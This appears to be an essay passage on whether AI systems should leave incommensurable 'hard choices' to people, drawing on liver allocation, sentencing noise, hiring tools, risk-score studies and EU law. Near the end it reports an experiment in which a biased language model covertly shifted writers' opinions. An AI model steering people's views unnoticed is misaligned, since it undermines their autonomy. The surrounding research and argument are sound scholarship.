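The employer, the engineers and the applicants all have a stake in how fairness is defined. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue that such choices are political because the parties have different interests and unequal power. They want developers to anticipate hard choices and give the people affected ways to respond, instead of deciding for them. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as the form of feedback particular to democracies, since it indicates that a rule needs changing. They also distinguish uncertainty about norms, which a machine might reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists for it to learn.

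Unlike Chang, they use "commitment" to mean a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how the system will operate. This is an advantage in public decisions. If a firm promises applicants equal opportunity, it clearly has a reason to provide it, and the applicants can complain if it doesn't.

However, disagreement between parties isn't the same as incommensurability. A woman who would make the shortlist only under demographic parity and a man who would lose his place under it may each find it easy to choose between the rules. Their conflict would be just as political even if one rule were fairer. They should have a say mainly because the result affects them. If the rules are incommensurable, there is also no correct formula that the engineers could cite to dismiss either person.

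### Who gets the next liver

In the United States, a patient's chance of a liver transplant used to depend heavily on where they lived. *Gerrymandering for Justice* (2015) cites an analysis of patients who scored 38 out of 40 on MELD, the standard measure of how urgently someone needs a liver. These patients had an 86 per cent chance of a transplant within 90 days in a favourable postal area and an 18 per cent chance in an unfavourable one, where the rest could expect to die within that time. Attempts to reduce the gap caused so much conflict among transplant specialists that the period became known as the "liver wars".

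Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, describe the design of the simulations behind Wang's example of organ allocation. They used records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011, ran each policy 20 times and averaged the results. The policies belonged to seven types of scheme. Some redrew the districts within which hospitals shared organs, and others drew circles around the donor hospital and gave priority to patients inside them. One type ranked most patients nationally by the score in Wang's example:

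urgency − *λ* × distance from the donor hospital

The researchers could set *λ*, the penalty for each mile, at any level, including zero, which would ignore distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 38 and is 500 miles away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is 50 miles away. If *λ* is 0.01, they score 33 and 29.5, so the sicker patient gets the liver. If *λ* is 0.02, they score 28 and 29, so the nearer patient gets it.

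For each policy, the team recorded deaths, transplants, transport distances and how much access varied between areas. Pareto optimisation could then eliminate some policies, but policymakers still had to choose among the rest.

The same project also involved a different kind of decision, about how to measure urgency. The team had used machine learning to develop a new measure, which predicts whether a patient will die or become ineligible within three months. By the team's own estimate, based on simulations of the district system then in force, using it instead of MELD would have reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year. If the estimate is right, nobody has a reason of self-formation to keep using the less accurate measure, because predicting who will die has a right answer, which setting *λ* may not.

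Pareto optimisation can't show that the surviving policies are incommensurable. Parent and Caplan (2017), in *Fair is fair*, called the regional differences in death rates inequitable and argued that the country must redistribute its livers. They were therefore claiming that some policies are better than others. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a proposal by the medical ethicist Robert Veatch to rank principles of justice above principles about consequences. Anyone who accepts such a ranking will find fewer of these choices hard.

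Some criticism of the liver allocation policy that the United States adopted in February 2020 also implies that a better one was available. The policy gives priority to patients within circles of fixed size around the donor hospital. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, critics object that a circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the entire mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City covers mostly sparsely populated land. Bertsimas and colleagues had simulated a scheme that sized the circles by the number of patients waiting inside them. If that scheme would have made access more equal without making anything else worse, the choice between the two wasn't hard, and the policymakers made a mistake.

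Still, some range of values for *λ* plausibly has no best value, because a slightly lower penalty gives distant patients a fairer chance and a slightly higher one wastes less time in transport. If so, premise 1 is true of this choice. But it would be grotesque to let the committee members make the choice because of what it does for their characters. Better reasons are that they can hear from patients in both kinds of area, have to explain themselves in public, and can change the rule if it works badly.

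These are reasons for people to choose the rule, but not to choose each recipient. Wang points out that once the parameters are fixed, every individual allocation follows automatically. A surgeon who decided afresh between the two patients each time would have many opportunities for self-formation, but the patients would have less idea of their chances. Discretion also lets other motives influence the choice. *Fairness Lost*, a blog post that quotes a press report on American transplants, describes hospitals that receive open offers of organs and often give them to healthier patients, who are more likely to improve the hospital's one-year survival figures. This evidence is second-hand, but the incentive is easy to understand.

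Lung allocation already uses this division of labour. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* reports that the United States has allocated all lungs from deceased donors under a new policy since March 9, 2023. Before the national transplant network chose the policy, researchers worked with it to explore the trade-offs by computer. They projected from simulations that the policy would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20 per cent.

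### Inconsistent people and uniform machines

If people decide each case themselves, they will treat similar cases differently. One judge might send a burglar to prison while another gives community work to a burglar with the same record and the same crime. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" and regard it as a reason to rely more on algorithms.

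Tasioulas replies that much of what looks like noise may be acceptable. Two judges can give different sentences without either being wrong, if both sentences are permissible. He adds that Kahneman and his co-authors treat bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and so neglect the seriousness of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. Judges who weigh these factors differently will decide differently. An algorithm that only predicted reoffending would remove this variation by ignoring those factors.

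But this doesn't answer the burglar who went to prison. If his crime had been worse, the judge could point to that. Since the reasons permitted either sentence, only the courtroom he was in explains the difference. Incommensurability means the judges made no mistake, but it also means they can give him no reason for the difference. Tasioulas recognises this difficulty, and says there is no guarantee that any one balance between judges' autonomy and equal treatment is best overall.

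Even if judges' self-formation deserves weight, it could excuse only some of the variation in their decisions. It might explain why one judge is consistently merciful and another consistently severe, but it wouldn't excuse a judge who treats similar cases differently from one day to the next, because that shows no settled character. Researchers could separate the two kinds of variation by giving judges the same files twice, some months apart.

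In hiring, inconsistency matters less and can even help. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this rule is foolish but doesn't normally wrong the applicants, because employers have no general duty to them to pursue their own aims efficiently. (They make exceptions for rules that discriminate by race or sex, and for criminal justice.) They worry instead about the same foolish rule being used everywhere.

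Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a fifth of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million. If they all use one program with the same error rate, the chance is one in five. Qualified applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections in both cases, but the shared program concentrates them on people who then can't find work. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening tool. Using rival programs may not help much, because programs trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

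In hiring, Raz's ideal of autonomy applies better to excluded applicants than to the employer's self-formation. Creel and Hellman give one possible reason why such exclusion is wrong: it may leave a person with too little opportunity for autonomy. If every orchestra's software rejects an applicant, she can't become an orchestral clarinettist, however firmly she has chosen music.

The remedy doesn't have to be human, though. Creel and Hellman describe 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One program finds nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another finds nine but misses Alice. If every employer uses the first program, Juan never gets an interview. If the software picks one of the two programs at random for each decision, Juan and Alice both have a chance, and the employers lose no accuracy. Human managers also provide variety, but if they share a prejudice, they can all reject the same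 applicant too.

Random selection would be a poor remedy in court because it would reproduce the inconsistency the burglar complained about. A defendant can't choose another judge after a bad decision, as a job applicant can try another employer. The patient waiting for a liver is closer to the defendant, since there may be no time for a second attempt. This counts in favour of a single national rule.

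## What keeping the decision with a person requires in practice

A transplant network can settle a hard choice once by writing a rule, then let software apply it to each patient. Most people have no such rule for their own lives. If they want software to take over their easier decisions, the software needs a way to leave the hard ones to them.

### Stopping to ask

Chang proposes that the machine choose when one option is better. When the options are on a par, it should "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes from Chang's chapter *Human in the Loop!*. The person then commits to an option, or drifts into one, and the machine continues.

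People already control machines in other ways. Chang mentions autonomous weapons that a person has to launch, weapons whose attacks a person can abort, and learning systems that consult people when their goals are uncertain. These controls prevent dangerous actions or supply missing information. Chang's machine would stop even if both options were harmless and it had every relevant fact, because no further fact would make either option better.

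Chang's earlier position was less specific about which decisions people should keep. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), she hoped that engineers would build machines that could represent parity, so that people could safely hand over many of their decisions. If that proved impossible, she thought machines should serve as calculators and make no decisions for us. Her later proposal lets machines make the decisions that have a best option. It leaves the rest to people because she thinks machines can never make commitments as people do, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports on a talk Chang gave in February 2025.

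Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which Chang and a group of engineers are testing this approach in simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would change how the algorithm handles later cases. The team is also building a prototype app for personal decisions. A user describes her choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, takes her through the values at stake, and prompts her to consider which commitments she might make.

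Changing the algorithm after each answer suits recruitment better than personal decisions. If the committee decides that creativity matters more than reliability, later applicants for the same job can expect the same standard. But suppose someone commits herself to financial security at 25 and the app stores her answer. When she is 35, it might rank law above music without telling her that she had a choice. Since Chang thinks people can undo their commitments at any time, the app would have to check whether she still held this one.

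In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that if machines go wrong only in hard cases, most of their decisions will be fine. Chang replies by comparing the machines to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and move to a particular city. None of these choices need be bad, but a child who followed all her parents' wishes would become the person they wanted. The loss builds up over many choices, so checking each one for a mistake would not reveal it.

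The comparison is persuasive about careers and marriages, but Chang's machine would stop far more often, because she counts a choice as hard whenever the options are on a par. One example in her 2025 talk was whether to eat cereal or a doughnut. Someone who had to answer such questions all day would soon answer them without thinking. On Chang's account this is drifting, which is rational, though she told Cherwell that drifting "would be a shame". So a machine that stops lets people commit themselves but can't ensure that they do.

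### Deferring, picking and resolving

Wang has several objections to this proposal, including that people have never required ordinary software to recognise hard choices and that Chang doesn't specify which systems she means. A chatbot that calls a choice hard has handed it back to the user as soon as it finishes its answer, whereas a program that acts on someone's behalf has to interrupt what it is doing to hand the choice back.

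His point about ordinary software is a good reply to someone who thinks a machine must resemble us to be acceptable. It is weaker against the five premises, which apply to any automated process. People may have long accepted software only because it seldom chose things like careers for them.

Wang's more practical objection is that stopping to ask a person can defeat the purpose of automation. He mentions driving, algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. If a trading program has to balance risk against return within a second, the opportunity may be gone before its owner has read the question. Chang admits that redesigning AI to recognise hard choices will be expensive, but the delay is a separate problem, and cheaper computers won't shorten the wait for a person's answer.

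Wang distinguishes three ways to handle a hard choice once a machine has identified it:

- **Defer.** The machine passes the choice to a person.
- **Pick.** The machine selects an option arbitrarily, most likely at random.
- **Resolve.** The machine revises its own objectives through deliberation until it prefers one option.

Picking at random is fast and takes few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. He thinks engineers have some reason to attempt the third way, building a machine that can revise its own objectives, only if some cases suit neither of the other two. Such a case would have to involve a serious decision that can't wait for a person and shouldn't be left to chance. No existing machine can revise its objectives in the way he has in mind, so designers who face such a case today have to settle for one of the first two ways or find another.

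Designers often have people settle the trade-off in advance instead, as in Wang's own example of liver allocation. By his definition, a program that applies fixed weights hasn't resolved anything, but the people who chose the weights may have. This makes his argument for the third way weaker than it looks, because a rule that people made a year earlier may settle a decision that has to be made too fast for a person. New hard choices will still come up that the rule doesn't settle, and for those the designers must still choose among the three ways.

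### A career and a swerving car

Suppose a career app lists law and music as incommensurable for its user. She has months to think, the choice will shape her for decades, and she will live with most of the consequences, so there is little downside to leaving the decision to her. If the app picked one arbitrarily, she would get an acceptable career without having taken a stand, and if it resolved the choice by taking a stand itself, that stand would be the app's rather than hers.

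If a self-driving car comes upon a fox, and swerving and staying on course are both acceptable, the car may as well choose. In her 2021 essay, Chang uses this case to object that a car which swerves, at a slight risk to its passenger, acts on values that aren't human. But the passenger wouldn't have time to decide before the car reached the fox. The choice is also unlikely to form her character, and a swerve puts other road users at risk as well as her.

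The two cases differ in several ways, so it helps to start with the career choice and change one thing at a time. If law were clearly better than music, her interest in shaping who she becomes would give her no reason to reject the app's answer. If she were choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a weekend, it would give her only a very weak reason. If she had two seconds to decide, she would act on reflex rather than make a considered choice. And if the app were choosing a burglar's sentence, her interest in shaping who she becomes would be a poor reason to give the burglar for letting her decide instead. The case for leaving a decision with a person is therefore strongest when the options are incommensurable, the decision is important, there is time to deliberate, and the effects fall mainly on that person.

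Kozlovski would object to part of this list. He argues that it doesn't matter whether a decision is personal, because some personal decisions have a correct answer and some impersonal ones, such as how to share out scarce health resources, may not. He is right that being personal doesn't make a choice hard, but a choice's effects on the chooser help determine whether her interest in forming herself is a good reason for her to make it.

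The argument applies only when the options are incommensurable, and it is stronger when the decision is more important. Time is the easiest condition to change, because people can often decide earlier. A car's owner, for example, could take as long as she likes to choose between a gentle and a brisk driving style before she sets off. She also has time to decide how much risk the car imposes on cyclists, but they have at least as much at stake as she does, so that decision belongs in a public rule rather than in her settings.

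People have to sort decisions, rather than devices, into those they keep and those they hand over. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, points out that most of us let Google Maps choose our route, and asks whether we would let a car choose our destination. Little is probably lost if the car chooses a supermarket. But choosing which city someone should live in is much like choosing a career, whether the program that does it runs in a car or on a phone.

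### Having the last word

A person can make the final decision and still have little control over the outcome if software has already narrowed the options. Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager who uses software to cut 250 applicants to five or six and then chooses whom to interview. She has full authority over the shortlist, but if some of the rejected applicants were neither better nor worse than those who remained, the software has already made some of the hard choices without her seeing them. Similarly, a career app that showed only law and accountancy would make a hard choice for a user who might have chosen music. A system built to Chang's design would have to stop before discarding such options, not only when comparing the last two.

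Institutions can also penalise people for disagreeing with a machine. NarxCare predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled as overprescribers, and may lose their licences or face prosecution. A doctor facing those penalties can override the system only by putting her career at risk.

Milder pressure to follow a recommendation may matter more when options are incommensurable. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) quotes an earlier version of a California bill that would have required judges to state their reasons whenever their release decisions departed from the recommendations of pretrial services. Where the recommendation is correct, this rule would discourage mistakes. But in a hard choice neither option is better, so a judge who departs from the recommendation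 can explain what is good about her option but can't show that it is better, while a judge who follows the recommendation doesn't have to explain anything. The rule would therefore push judges towards the machine's recommendation in every hard choice.

### How advice changes what people weigh

Advice can change how much weight a person gives to different values, even if nobody limits her options or penalises her for disagreeing. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must weigh his liberty against the risk that he will abscond or reoffend. Many American courts give them a computer-generated risk score. Supporters say the score only improves the judge's estimate of the risk and leaves the weighing to the judge.

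In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 members of the American public recruited online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans, where the risk of default competes with the aim of helping people on low incomes. In each setting, all participants saw a short profile, and half also saw a risk score, given as a percentage with no recommendation.

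If people who see a risk score detain more defendants, they may have raised their estimates of the risk, or they may care more about the same risk. Earlier experiments, with 83 law students and 340 judges, couldn't separate these two effects. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of their participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions, because asking the decision-makers about risk would itself have made risk more prominent. They then compared decisions made with and without the score about defendants whom participants saw as equally risky.

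The score made people's risk estimates more accurate, but it also changed how they weighed risk against other considerations. In the loans setting, participants became more reluctant to lend at every level of perceived risk. In the pretrial setting, they became more sensitive to increases in risk. As an invented example, suppose that people without a score refuse 20 per cent of low-risk cases and 50 per cent of high-risk ones. The loans effect might raise these rates to 25 and 55 per cent, while the pretrial effect might keep the low-risk rate at 20 per cent and raise the high-risk rate to 60.

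Green and Chen estimated the consequences by simulating decisions about more than 4,000 defendants and applicants. They compared the outcomes with those expected if the score had only improved people's estimates. The shift in how people balanced competing considerations reduced government lending by 8.3 per cent and increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9 per cent. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that participants didn't seem to realise their thinking had changed.

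The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and real judges may behave differently. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals share many of the biases that experiments find in the public. The risk estimates also came from different people than the decisions did. If people take a score more seriously when deciding someone's fate than when estimating his risk, part of the apparent change in values could be a change in beliefs about risk.

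Studies show that professionals don't always follow a tool's recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that in a trial of a risk tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge went against its recommendations in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. This is mildly reassuring, since the middle may be where the reasons for and against intervening are hardest to rank. But neither result rules out the shift that Green and Chen found. A judge could reject 30 per cent of a tool's recommendations and still give risk more weight in every case than she would have without the tool.

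The Dane County tool also went beyond percentages like Green and Chen's by recommending either cash bail or release without a deposit. A formula produced the recommendation by combining the tool's risk scores with other information, such as how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction would tolerate. Someone had therefore decided how to balance risk against liberty before the judge saw the case.

An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, which Buijsman and colleagues describe, comes closer to self-formation because it measured people's own opinions. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Their writing tended to favour the same side, and so did the views they gave the researchers afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

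If two options are incommensurable, a shift in how much weight a person gives to a value needn't lead to a worse decision. Suppose she could reasonably give financial security a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and an app that reports salaries to the nearest dollar moves her from 0.4 to 0.6. She then takes the legal career, which was permissible all along. The problem is that she never decided to care more about security. Friends and parents influence people in this way too, but usually in different directions, whereas a popular app could push millions of users in the same direction.

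Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", meaning features that slow people down enough to reflect on their values. They also recommend giving people and machines separate tasks. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for further tests. A career app could similarly ask its user to write down which trade-offs she would accept before it showed her any figures. It is uncertain whether this would protect her, and Buijsman and colleagues say that friction needs more testing. Researchers could test the app by adapting Green and Chen's method. They would show some users the facts about two careers, have others also answer the app's questions about values, and check whether the questions consistently moved people towards one career.

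### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

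Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

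Neither article depends on whether the options are incommensurable. Article 22 can apply to an automatic loan refusal even when refusing is plainly correct. It doesn't apply to an app that recommends a career but leaves the decision to the user, and if she explicitly agrees to let the app decide, the exception for consent may apply. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a system can create those risks whether or not its decisions have right answers.

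Legal scholars disagree about why anyone should have a right to a human decision. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a "Better Decision Argument", which holds that the principles behind such a right support only a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. When the options are incommensurable, neither decision is better, so this argument can't settle whether a person or a machine should make the final choice.

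Adding a person may not achieve what legislators want. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against adding a human to a process to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, because people and machines behave differently together than apart. Green and Chen's participants are an example. Article 14's warning about automation bias might not have helped them, since someone can trust a risk score exactly as much as it deserves and still come away caring more about risk.
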